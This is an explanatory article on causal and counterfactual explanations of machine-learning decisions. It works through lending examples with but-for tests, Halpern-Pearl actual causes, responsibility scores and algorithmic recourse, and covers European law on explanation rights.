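# Counterfactual and regularity-based causal explanations of machine-learning decisions

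## What does it mean to explain a model's decision by its causes?

A causal explanation of a machine-learning decision identifies what brought about a particular output of a trained model, such as a lender's system refusing an applicant or an image classifier mislabeling a photograph. The subject draws on philosophy, which has long debated what causation is, and on explainable AI, the branch of computer science that tries to make AI outputs understandable to people. "Decision" is used broadly in this literature. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) uses it for any output of an AI system, from a category to a choice of action.

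Most methods in use are counterfactual. They change something and check whether the output changes. Regularity accounts, a rival family, look for combinations of conditions that guarantee the output and include no unnecessary conditions. Both need the same basic vocabulary and some clarity about what sort of thing could cause a model's output.

A trained model is a mathematical function that takes an input, often a list of values called features, and returns an output such as a score or a label. During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit a set of examples well enough. The parameters then stay fixed, so the same input always yields the same output unless the designers have deliberately added randomness. This makes a model unusually convenient for causal inquiry, because an investigator can run it again with one thing changed as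 often as she likes, which she cannot do with a car crash or a patient.

### Four places to look for a cause

When a lender's model refuses an applicant, four kinds of causes can all explain the same refusal. One is a fact in the world, such as the loss of her job in March. Another is an input feature, such as the value "low" in the income field on her form. A third is an internal component, such as a unit deep in the network that produced a large value. The fourth is the training, such as the lender's use of loans from a recession, when many people on low incomes failed to repay.

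Karimi (2026), in *Position*, sorts requests for explanation in a similar way. Some are about the world ("Why are most successful applicants male?"), some are about the model's internals, such as its weights or architecture, and some are about a single decision ("How can I change my loan rejection?"). Karimi blames much of the disagreement among explanation methods on researchers' neglect of the causal models that would settle such questions. The sorting is useful even if one doubts that diagnosis, since two explanations of the same rejection may differ only because they answer different questions.

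The distinction people most easily miss is between facts about the world and the values in a model's input. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses separate variables for an object's true features and for the values entered into the algorithm. The two usually agree, but suppose a clerk mistakenly records a default that never happened, and the model refuses the application because of that entry. The direction of causation can also differ. A disease causes symptoms, but in a diagnostic program the symptom entries cause the output "disease".

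The distinction also matters when the records are accurate, because facts in the world influence one another. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) describes a bank's risk network with five yes/no features and a causal model of how those features affect each other in the world. The sample applicant has a high income, high expenses and negative cashflow, and the network's risk score of 0.66 exceeds the bank's limit of 0.5. In the causal model, this applicant's expenses depend on income, so a lower income would also have lowered expenses and changed two of the network's inputs, while editing only the income field changes one.

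Someone auditing the network needs to know how editing a single field affects the decision, while someone advising the applicant needs to know the effect of changing the applicant's actual circumstances. In a case study on the U.S. food-aid programme SNAP, Strobel and colleagues found that treating the features as independent more than doubled the median number of causes reported, and that 14.9 per cent of the reported causes were spurious. That figure depends on the accuracy of their causal model of the applicants, which the method assumes.

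Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, examines a network's internal components. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* describes the field's aim as finding the components whose activations are causally responsible for a behaviour. These components include neurons, layers and modules (*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, 2026). A component and an input feature can both be causes of the same decision. The income field affects the score through units inside the network, so a full account could mention both.

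Training is the hardest of the four to pin down. The natural test, as *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) sets it out, is to remove some of the training examples, train again by the same procedure, and compare the two models on the case in question. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, generalise this. For them the influence of an example is the average value of

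B(altered model) − B(original model),

where B measures some behaviour of interest, and where the investigator must say both what she does to the example and how the altered model then comes about. They tested how much these choices matter on a simple classifier of clothing pictures, for which they could calculate the effects accurately. Deleting an example and giving it extra weight led to different rankings of the most influential examples. The effect of one small update step was almost uncorrelated with the effect of letting the model settle into a new optimum. So "this training example caused the output" is incomplete until someone says what would have happened in its place, and the same is true, less visibly, of every claim about causes that rests on a comparison with what did not happen.

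### Causal models and interventions

A structural causal model makes that comparison explicit. It is a set of variables with an equation for each that says how its value is fixed by others, apart from the exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model. The stock example in philosophy has two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Both have good aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) models it with these equations, in which 1 stands for "yes" and 0 for "no":

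- Suzy throws = 1
- Billy throws = 1
- Suzy's rock hits = Suzy throws
- Billy's rock hits = Billy throws, and Suzy's rock does not hit
- Bottle shatters = Suzy's rock hits, or Billy's rock hits

The equations run one way only. Whether Suzy throws settles whether her rock hits, but cancelling the hit does not undo the throw.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its own equation, and recomputes the rest. If we set "Suzy's rock hits" to 0 and keep the other equations unchanged, Billy's rock hits and the bottle still shatters. This establishes a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened had something been different. Here, the counterfactual is that the bottle would still have shattered if Suzy's rock had missed.

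Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023), in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, use the example of a heated flat to distinguish observing, intervening and reasoning about counterfactuals. One can ask how likely the flat is to be warm given that the heating is on, how likely it is to become warm if one turns the heating on, or how warm it would have been had one kept the heating off. The last question concerns a particular day, and the answer depends on that day's weather. Carloni and colleagues also warn that "counterfactual" has a second use in explainable AI. A "counterfactual explanation" there means the smallest change to an input that changes a classifier's prediction, and finding one need not involve a causal model of the world.

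A neural network fits the definition of a structural causal model well. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small one as

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂),

where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the values in two hidden layers, and Y is the output. For a fixed input nothing in it is random. Setting a neuron to zero is an intervention, and so is overwriting its value with the one it had on another input. Anyone with no interest in the interior can use a model with just two levels, features and output, as *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) does. Either way the investigator starts with an advantage: the equations for rocks and bottles are somebody's hypothesis, while the equations of a network are the program itself.

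### From but-for causes to actual causes

A but-for cause is a factor without which the outcome would not have occurred. To identify one, lawyers "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes", as the U.S. Supreme Court put it in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020). An outcome can have many but-for causes. In the Court's example, one driver runs a red light, the other fails to signal a turn, and the collision would not have happened if either had driven correctly.

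The test concerns actual causes, meaning what caused one particular outcome on one occasion. The general claim that smoking causes cancer can be true even if a particular smoker's cancer was not caused by smoking. Similarly, a model may tend to refuse people on low incomes even though low income had nothing to do with its refusal of one of them. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) points out that most work on causality in machine learning concerns general causation, although explaining a single outcome requires finding its actual causes.

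A necessary condition is one without which the outcome does not occur, and a sufficient condition is one that guarantees it. Neither implies the other. Suppose someone wires a bomb to a Geiger counter beside a radioactive source, and the counter happens to click enough times to set it off. The wiring was necessary in the circumstances but not sufficient, since the counter might not have clicked enough. Suzy's throw was sufficient for the shattering, given her aim, but not necessary, because Billy threw too.

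The but-for test fails in two kinds of cases where more than one factor would have been enough for the outcome. In overdetermination, two or more sufficient factors operate together, as when two rocks strike a bottle at the same instant. In preemption, one factor brings about the outcome and cuts off a backup that would otherwise have done so. For example, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before a second rock arrives, or an assassin holds fire on seeing a partner shoot. The but-for test implies that neither Suzy nor the assassin who fired caused the outcome, because the backup would have produced it anyway.

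Hardly anyone accepts that verdict about preemption, but people disagree more about overdetermination. The philosopher David Lewis, whose 1973 theory is the best-known counterfactual account, thought cases of overdetermination were unsuitable for testing a theory because people have no clear judgements about them. A lender cannot set these cases aside, because an applicant with two bad marks on file is as entitled to an answer as an applicant with one.

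### Ana and Ben

A small example shows the difficulty. A lender's model receives four yes/no features: A, the application is complete; I, the applicant has a low income; D, the applicant has high debt; F, the applicant has a recent default. The lender scores only complete applications. The model refuses (R) according to the formula

R = A ∧ ((I ∧ D) ∨ F),

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". In words: the model refuses a complete application if it shows low income together with high debt, or a recent default, or all of these. As a causal model this has one equation, the one for R, and the four inputs are exogenous. Outside the computer a low income may well lead to a default, but the question here is what the inputs did.

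Four yes/no features allow 16 cases, and 5 of them are refusals.

| I (low income) | D (high debt) | F (recent default) | R if A = 1 | R if A = 0 | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | **1** | 0 | |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 | |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** | 0 | |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | Ana, with A = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 | Ben, with A = 1 |

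Ana submitted a complete application with low income and high debt, but no recent default. Ben's application has all four features. The model refuses both. We apply the but-for test by flipping one feature at a time and recomputing R.

| Feature flipped | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A (complete → incomplete) | no refusal | no refusal |
| I (low income → not low) | no refusal | refusal |
| D (high debt → not high) | no refusal | refusal |
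| F (default flipped) | refusal | refusal |

For Ana, the but-for causes are the completeness of her form (A), her low income (I) and her high debt (D). Having several causes is common. In experiments by Strobel and colleagues, who use a more refined definition of actual cause, 68.7 per cent of predictions had more than one minimal cause. A loan officer would mention Ana's income and debt but not the completeness of her form, although all three pass the but-for test in the same way.

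The but-for test gives a worse result for Ben, since the only cause it identifies is A, the fact that he filled in the whole form. Without the default, the model would still refuse him for low income with high debt. Without the low income or the high debt, it would still refuse him for the default. The refusal is overdetermined because each ground is enough without the other, so the test counts neither as a cause. Ben's record is the same as Ana's plus a default, yet adding the default stops income and debt from counting as causes and doesn't count as one itself.

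The test correctly predicts that the model will refuse Ben again if he clears his default and changes nothing else, which is useful for him to know. But its results are not a complete list of causes. Cases like Ben's also occur outside textbook formulas. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes overdetermined structures as prevalent in neural networks, where disabling one component can leave the behaviour intact because a redundant pathway compensates.

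Flipping F and D together saves Ben from refusal, which suggests that an account can recover the causes the but-for test misses by considering changes in combination. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) recognises such weaker causes, which make a difference only when other factors are changed too. But allowing too many combinations risks counting factors that played no part in the decision as causes, so the definition has to specify which combinations are allowed.

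Recovering F, I and D would still leave A on both Ben's list and Ana's. People easily leave such factors out. Miller's survey of the social sciences found that people rarely expect a complete list of causes and pick one or two from many. The Supreme Court observed that an employee who has just lost a job will name the most direct cause, since reciting every but-for cause would be "tiring at best". Neither source gives a rule that a program could follow. In Ana's case, the but-for test gives the same result for A and D, so distinguishing the completed form from the debt requires some other criterion.

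## What does a counterfactual explanation tell the person affected?

A lender that has refused Ana a loan can give her a counterfactual explanation by naming a change that would have got her the loan, for example "if your debt had not been high, we would have accepted you". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this kind of explanation for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is told, "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan."

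Counterfactual explanations are meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better result next time. A lender can provide them without describing how its model works internally, which most applicants could not follow and most lenders would rather keep secret.

A full counterfactual explanation gives the actual values of some input variables and alternative values for them. It states that the model would have returned a different score if those variables had taken the alternative values and all other inputs had stayed the same. This change is an intervention on the model's inputs, and ideally it is as small as possible.

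### Searching for the nearest acceptance

Finding the smallest change is an optimisation problem. Let x be the applicant's actual input, f(x) the model's score for it and y′ the score she needs. The program looks for an altered input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term is a penalty for missing the target score, and the second is the distance from the original input. λ sets how heavily a miss counts. The program starts with a low λ, solves the problem, and repeats with a higher λ until the score is close enough to the target. Unlike in training, the program adjusts the example and keeps the parameters fixed.

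Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring the distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (the typical gap between a person's value and the median) and adding up the results. A change then counts for less in a feature that varies widely between people. Adding absolute changes rather than squared ones also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

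A lending rule from Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, is simple enough to search by hand. With salary s and bank balance b in thousands of dollars, the score is s + 5b − 225, and the lender approves at 0 or above. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, so her score is −25. Suppose the median absolute deviation is 20 for salaries and 5 for balances. The program must minimise

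λ(s′ + 5b′ − 225)² + |s′ − 75|/20 + |b′ − 25|/5.

One unit of distance raises the score by 20 points if spent on salary and by 25 if spent on the balance, so the solution with the smallest distance leaves the salary unchanged. Setting the derivative with respect to b′ to zero then gives b′ = 30 − 0.004/λ.

| λ | New balance b′ | Score | Penalty for the miss | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 26 | −20 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
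| 0.002 | 28 | −10 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 29.6 | −2 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 29.96 | −0.2 | 0.004 | 0.992 |

As λ rises, the balance approaches 30. The lender can tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with $30,000 in the bank. A neural network has no such simple formula, so the program moves downhill in many small steps from several random starting points. Different starting points may lead to different answers.

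### One decision, many explanations

The applicant would also have got the loan with a salary of $100,000 and the same balance, with a salary of $90,000 and a balance of $27,000, or with any other combination where s + 5b = 225. The explanation gave the $30,000 balance because it was the nearest of these options under the distance measure. If the median absolute deviation of balances had been $2,500 instead of $5,000, adding $5,000 to her balance would have been a change of 2 units, compared with 1.25 for adding $25,000 to her salary. The lender would then have told her that she needed to earn $25,000 more, even though her finances and the lending rule were the same.

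Real data offer far more alternatives. In *Generating Causally Compliant Counterfactual Explanations using ASP*, Dasgupta (2025) counted 240 sets of counterfactuals for rules learned from a German credit dataset, using only seven features.

Wachter and colleagues show how much the distance measure matters. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. They then looked for changes to each student's data that would have produced an average prediction. One student had a grade-point average of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3. Under a plain squared distance, which treats a grade point and an exam point as equal, the student would have needed a grade-point average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. Under the measure they recommend, the grade-point average stayed at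 2.7 and the LSAT score rose to 34.9.

In the same experiment, the counterfactuals produced with the recommended measure for the two black students changed their race to white as well as raising their LSAT scores. Those for the three white students changed only the LSAT score, so a white student who saw only his own explanation would have no sign that the network used race. Wachter and colleagues rightly conclude that a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that the decision depended on it, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

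A dishonest lender could use true counterfactuals to hide discrimination. Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, imagines a bank that designs its distance measure so that any change of race counts as larger than any change of income, savings or debt. An applicant whose race affected his refusal would then receive true counterfactuals that never mentioned race. An honest lender can produce the same gap by leaving out features that applicants cannot change, which is sensible when giving advice but makes discrimination harder to expose.

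Ben's case is awkward even if nobody acts in bad faith. The only single change that would have prevented his refusal is leaving his form incomplete. If the lender rules that out as useless, the remaining answers are no default and lower debt, or no default and a higher income. Each omits a feature that was part of the grounds for refusing him. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which would help Ben, but someone still has to decide which ones and how many.

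### Do these explanations identify causes?

Chou, Moreira and colleagues reviewed the main algorithms for counterfactual explanation in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They concluded that the algorithms find spurious correlations instead of causes because they aren't based on a formal theory of causation. Baron tests this claim using the theory of causation developed by computer scientist Judea Pearl and philosopher James Woodward. Woodward defines X as a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if some possible intervention on X changes Y or its probability while all other variables in the set stay fixed.

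A counterfactual that flips the decision by changing one input meets this definition. In the example above, the bank balance was a cause of the refusal. If a counterfactual changes several inputs at once, Baron treats the group as one variable, so the group is a cause and each member is part of that cause. The applicant therefore always receives some causal information about the model. Chou and colleagues' worry still applies to causes in the applicant's life, which Baron expressly sets aside.

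The person affected cannot count on a counterfactual explanation to give her every cause of the decision. A search for the nearest change ignores any feature that would flip the decision only at a more distant value, and someone who suspects discrimination needs to know about those features. Baron therefore proposes giving people two lists. The first would be a searchable database of every cause and part of a cause, for people who want to contest a decision. The second would contain practical changes, for people who want a different result next time. Baron leaves open whether a computer could produce the first list in reasonable time. Twenty features form more than a million groups, and each group has many possible values to try.

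The definition of a part of a cause is also too broad. Suppose the form asks for the applicant's favourite colour and the model ignores the answer. Changing the colour and the bank balance together flips the decision, while changing the colour alone does not, so the colour counts as part of a cause. A search for the nearest change that flips the decision would leave the colour out, because changing it adds distance without affecting the result, but Baron's exhaustive list includes it. The definition needs to require that every change in the group be necessary for the flip, as logicians do when they define a contrastive explanation.

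White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, accept that counterfactuals point to causes but call them "at best, shallow causal explanations". Their example is Mr Jones, whose bank refuses him at a salary of $32,000 and would have accepted him at $35,000. He can't tell whether a smaller rise would have brought him closer to acceptance, or whether the model ignores his salary until it reaches exactly $35,000. Perhaps $34,000 would have been enough if he had also enrolled on an MBA. They rely on Woodward's theory, which requires more of an explanation than of a cause. An explanation must include an approximately true equation linking the inputs to the output, and counterfactuals that the equation supports.

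In the lending example, an applicant who knows that she needs s + 5b to reach 225 can see that a dollar in the bank counts as much as five dollars of salary. She can work out every combination of salary and savings that would get her approved and choose the one that suits her. She could do none of this if she knew only that $30,000 in the bank would have been enough.

For models with no simple formula, CLEAR, a method by White and d'Avila Garcez, fits an equation to the model's behaviour around one person and reports the equation's error. In one case, a network estimated a 0.26 probability that a person earned more than $50,000. Changing the person's status to married raised this to 0.57, while the fitted equation predicted 0.61, an error of 0.04. Such equations can contain terms that most bank customers could not understand. White and d'Avila Garcez accept this and suggest that a customer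 may want to know only which features mattered most. That is sensible, but the person affected may still not get the equation that they argue makes the explanation satisfactory.

### Changing the input and changing one's life

All the counterfactuals so far change entries on a form, but the applicant has to change her circumstances, which affect one another. Researchers use the term "algorithmic recourse" for the problem of finding actions that would reverse a decision.

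Wachter and colleagues knowingly treat the features as independent. They argue that accurate causal models of people's lives are hard to build, and that one use of a counterfactual is to help someone spot a mistake in her records. Correcting a wrong entry does not change any other entry, so the assumption is reasonable for that purpose, but it can be badly wrong when the counterfactual is used as advice on what to do.

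Karimi and colleagues show this with the applicant who earns $75,000. Suppose that people in her position save 30 per cent of their salary, so that

b = 0.3s + u,

where u stands for everything else that affects her balance. The effect of a $10,000 pay rise then takes three steps to calculate:

1. Work out u from the facts: 25 − 0.3 × 75 = 2.5.
2. Set the salary to 85.
3. Recompute the rest: the balance becomes 0.3 × 85 + 2.5 = 28, and the score becomes 85 + 5 × 28 − 225 = 0.

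The lender approves her. A counterfactual that held her savings fixed would have specified a pay rise of $25,000 instead of $10,000. Karimi and colleagues measure effort by the size of a change relative to the feature's range. By that measure, the nearest counterfactual, $5,000 more in the bank, takes about twice as much effort as the $10,000 rise.

The advice can also fail because of side effects. Suppose she takes a job in an expensive city to earn the recommended $100,000, and her savings fall by $3,000. Her score becomes 100 + 5 × 22 − 225 = −15, and the lender refuses her again.

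Karimi and colleagues also tried their method on real credit data from Germany. For a 32-year-old man whom the model had classed as a risky customer, the nearest counterfactual was being six years older. Their method instead recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which they counted as 42 per cent less effort. Across 50 people with unfavourable decisions, acting on the nearest counterfactual took on average 39 per cent more effort than following their method when the model was a logistic regression, and 65 per cent more when it was a decision tree. These figures depend on causal equations fitted to the data with linear regression, and on a debatable choice of how many dollars of credit count as equal to a year of waiting.

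Causal links also change what counts as possible advice. People cannot change their race, but they can change their credit score indirectly by changing something that affects it. In an example from Dasgupta, a bank rejects John for a low credit score. Telling him to raise it is useless because he cannot do so directly. A useful explanation gives him a sequence of steps in which he clears his debts, his score rises to 620, and the bank approves the loan.

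Recourse is limited because it requires a causal model of the applicant's circumstances, and White and d'Avila Garcez point out that the true model is rarely known. It also requires the lender to keep the same decision model. If the lender retrains it while the applicant is saving, she may reach the old threshold and find that it no longer applies.

### What people learn from them

Researchers have proposed more than a hundred methods for generating counterfactual explanations, but have seldom tested whether the explanations help people. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review of 117 papers, of which only 21 per cent included a test with users.

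In their own experiment, 127 participants tried to predict the decisions of a simulated app that judged whether people were over the alcohol limit for driving. Participants first made 40 predictions and saw the correct answer after each. A group of 41 also saw counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units of alcohol instead of 4. A group of 43 saw causal explanations ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"), and another 43 saw only a description of the result. Everyone then made 40 more predictions without feedback or explanations.

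| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual (41) | 63.6% | 27.83 | 26.15 |
| Causal (43) | 61.4% | 22.79 | 20.21 |
| Description only (43) | 59.0% | 25.86 | 23.12 |

The counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the group given descriptions, but the difference was only about four correct answers out of 80. It did not predict significantly better than the causal group, though it reported clearly more satisfaction and trust. Whether people like counterfactual explanations is therefore poor evidence of how much they have learned from them.

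The comparison is also slightly biased against causal explanations, because the causal sentence repeated a value that participants could already see in the table, while the counterfactual sentence added a value on the other side of the limit. A causal explanation that stated the general rule, as White and d'Avila Garcez recommend, might have done better.

Warren and colleagues also describe an earlier study of a simulated app that advised on insulin doses. Participants who saw rules contrasting the app's advice with an alternative felt that they understood the app better, but they were no better at predicting its advice, and they tended to follow it even when it was wrong.

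### What European law asks for

In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contained no binding right to an explanation. The EU's highest court read the law differently in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision.

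According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. The court added that one suitable approach could be to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Giving only the nearest counterfactual would probably not satisfy the ruling, because it leaves out data that the company used but the counterfactual did not change. A company that claims that the information is a trade secret must show it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side.

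Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The text, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

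Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The amending law of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change that date. But Article 86 may have little practical effect yet, because the amended text at artificialintelligenceact.eu postpones the rules that classify such systems as high-risk, along with most duties attached to them, to 2 December 2027. It also exempts high-risk systems already in use by then unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A private lender that keeps its present model unchanged could therefore remain outside Article 86 even after 2027, but it would still owe applicants an explanation under the GDPR for decisions the GDPR covers.

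## How does a structural causal model identify the causes of a classifier's output?

The but-for test identifies only Ben's completed form as a cause of his refusal, and the nearest counterfactual omits part of the grounds for refusing him. Computer scientists who want a full list of causes mostly use Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of a cause, which Halpern simplified in 2015. It extends the but-for test by letting the investigator change several variables together and hold others at their actual values while doing so.

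### Halpern's definition of an actual cause

Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, set out the definition as three conditions. Let X stand for one or more variables in a structural causal model, and x for their actual values. Then X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. X really had the values x, and the outcome really occurred.
2. There are different values x′ for X, and a (possibly empty) set W of other variables, such that the outcome does not occur if we set X to x′ and hold W at its actual values.
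3. No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

If W is empty, the second condition is the but-for test. The third condition excludes unnecessary members, such as the applicant's favourite colour, which counted as part of a cause under Baron's definition.

The set W, which researchers call a witness, deals with preemption. In the rock-throwing example, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and cancel Suzy's throw, no rock hits and the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is an actual cause. Billy's throw is not, since Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whether or not he throws. The variables in W must keep their actual values because, if we could pretend that Suzy's rock had missed, the outcome would depend on Billy's throw, which would then count as a cause too.

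Halpern allows only variables with equations to be causes, so to apply the definition to Ben, we give each feature a trivial equation that copies its value from the application. The model's rule for refusal is still R = A ∧ ((I ∧ D) ∨ F), where A stands for a complete application, I for low income, D for high debt and F for a recent default.

| Features changed | Result for Ben | Actual cause? |
|---|---|---|
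| A | no refusal | yes |
| F, I or D alone | refusal | no |
| F and I | no refusal | yes |
| F and D | no refusal | yes |
| I and D | refusal | no |
| F, I and D | no refusal | no, since F and I are enough |

The causes are therefore {A}, {F, I} and {F, D}. Witnesses make no difference in this model, because changing one feature does not change the others. Halpern also counts every member of a cause as a cause, so all four features count as causes in Ben's case. For Ana, who has no default, the causes are {A}, {I} and {D}, the same as under the but-for test.

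### Ranking causes by responsibility

Some causes seem to matter more than others, and in 2004 Chockler and Halpern proposed a measure of this called the degree of responsibility. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, give the current version for a cause X with witness W:

responsibility = 1 / (number of variables in X + number of variables in W),

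using the smallest total that satisfies the definition. A feature that is only part of a cause gets the score of the smallest cause it belongs to. Suzy's throw scores 1/2, because showing that the bottle depended on it requires one change and one variable held fixed. Billy's throw scores 0.

In Ben's case, A scores 1, while F, I and D score 1/2 each. The measure ranks the completed form above the default, the low income and the high debt, though a loan officer would mention only the other three. This is because a factor's responsibility falls as more variables must be changed or held fixed to make the outcome depend on it, and every refusal depends on A with no such adjustments. For Ana, A, I and D all score 1, so the measure does not separate the background condition from the grounds for refusal. Some researchers add a ranking of normality to the measure to rank causes like A lower.

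### Same outputs, different causes

Suppose the lender rewrites its program to save time. The new version looks for a recent default first, and if it finds one it refuses the application without looking at income or debt. Let C be 1 if the program runs the income-and-debt check and the applicant fails it:

- C = I ∧ D ∧ ¬F
- R = A ∧ (F ∨ C)

The symbol ¬ means "not". This program gives the same answer as the old one for all 16 possible applications, but the causes of Ben's refusal are different. Ben has a default, so the program never runs the second check, and C is 0. If C is held at 0 and the default is removed, the model no longer refuses him, so F is now an actual cause by itself, with C as the witness. Income and debt are no longer on the list of causes. Changing either or both doesn't prevent the refusal, and any larger set that does prevent it already contains F or A, so the third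 condition rules it out.

The lender could equally have put the income-and-debt check first and skipped the default check for anyone who failed it. By the same reasoning, I and D would then each be a cause, but F would not.

| Program | Causes of Ben's refusal |
|---|---|
| Considers all the grounds together | {A}, {F, I}, {F, D} |
| Checks for default first, then stops | {A}, {F} |
| Checks income and debt first, then stops | {A}, {I}, {D} |

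Input–output behaviour therefore does not determine actual causation. An auditor who can submit any number of applications but cannot see the code has no way to tell which of these programs refused Ben.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan rejection whose cause would matter in court. A bank rejects all women outright and checks the credit scores of men only. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. Neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test, because a man with her credit would have failed the check and a woman with good credit would still have been rejected outright. But the bank never checked Alice's credit, so she did not actually fail a credit check. If that fact is held fixed, changing her gender gets her the loan and changing her credit does not, so only her gender was a cause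 of the rejection.

Urbaniak and colleagues support this verdict with a separate argument, which traces the program's steps on Alice's application and finds that her credit score affects nothing that in turn affects the decision. They contrast this with SHAP, a popular tool that divides responsibility for an output among the features. SHAP tends to assign about equal responsibility to Alice's gender and her credit score.

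The test relies on an odd scenario. To show that the default caused Ben's refusal, we imagined an applicant with low income, high debt and no default who does not fail the income-and-debt check. No application could produce that combination; someone would have to overwrite C. Even so, the verdict matches the order of events inside the program, which the witness is meant to capture.

A more serious difficulty is that the answer depends on whether the causal model includes C. If the investigator leaves it out and writes a single equation for R, the definition gives the first row of the table for all three programs. She can read the right variables from the code of a short program, but a neural network has thousands of unlabeled internal values, and identifying causes among them raises further problems.

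### What counts as an explanation

Halpern defines an explanation separately from a cause, relative to a set K of situations that the listener considers possible. X = x explains an outcome relative to K if:

- setting X to x produces the outcome in every situation in K;
- whenever X = x and the outcome occur together in K, some member of X is part of an actual cause of the outcome;
- no smaller part of X meets these two requirements;
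- X = x and the outcome do occur together somewhere in K.

Under the lender's original program, Ben's refusal has two explanations for a listener who considers all 16 applications possible: his application was complete and showed a default, or it was complete and showed low income with high debt. If the listener already knows that the application was complete, the explanations are just {F} and {I, D}, which is close to what a loan officer would say.

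But the explanation omits A only because the listener knows about it. Someone who knew of the default, and wondered whether Ben had finished the form, would get {A} as the only explanation. The definition lets people leave out background conditions but doesn't specify which conditions those are.

Real explanations rarely hold without exception, so Halpern also defines partial explanations, which have two probabilities. The first is the probability that setting X to x produces the outcome. The second is the probability that X contributes to an actual cause, given that X = x and the outcome both occur. Suppose the eight kinds of complete application are equally common, and someone explains a refusal by low income alone. Giving every applicant a low income would lead to refusal in 6 of the 8 cases, so the first probability is 3/4. Three kinds of refused applicant have low income, and income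 is part of a cause for all but the one with a default and no high debt, so the second probability is 2/3.

### Explanations that people can act on

Beckers (2022) points out in *Causal Explanations and XAI* that a condition can be sufficient in more than one sense when features affect one another. In his example, which adapts the lending rule from the previous section, salary plus five times savings must exceed $225,000, and savings equal 30 per cent of salary plus an initial deposit.

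An applicant with a salary of $50,000 and a deposit of $25,000 has $40,000 in savings and qualifies. Her salary and deposit are *weakly* sufficient, meaning they guarantee the loan as long as nobody interferes with anything else. If she concludes that her savings no longer matter and spends $20,000 of them, the lender will refuse her. Savings of $45,001 are *directly* sufficient, meaning they guarantee the loan whatever her salary and deposit are.

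Beckers proposes that a *sufficient explanation* should give both the values that guarantee the outcome and the variables that people must leave unchanged for the guarantee to hold. He does not require the values to be directly sufficient. The applicant would learn that her salary and deposit are enough as long as she does not change her savings.

His *counterfactual explanation* adds a contrast with other values and states the assumptions behind it. The applicant in the previous section who needed a $10,000 pay rise would also learn that the advice holds only if her initial deposit stays the same and her savings continue to grow with her salary.

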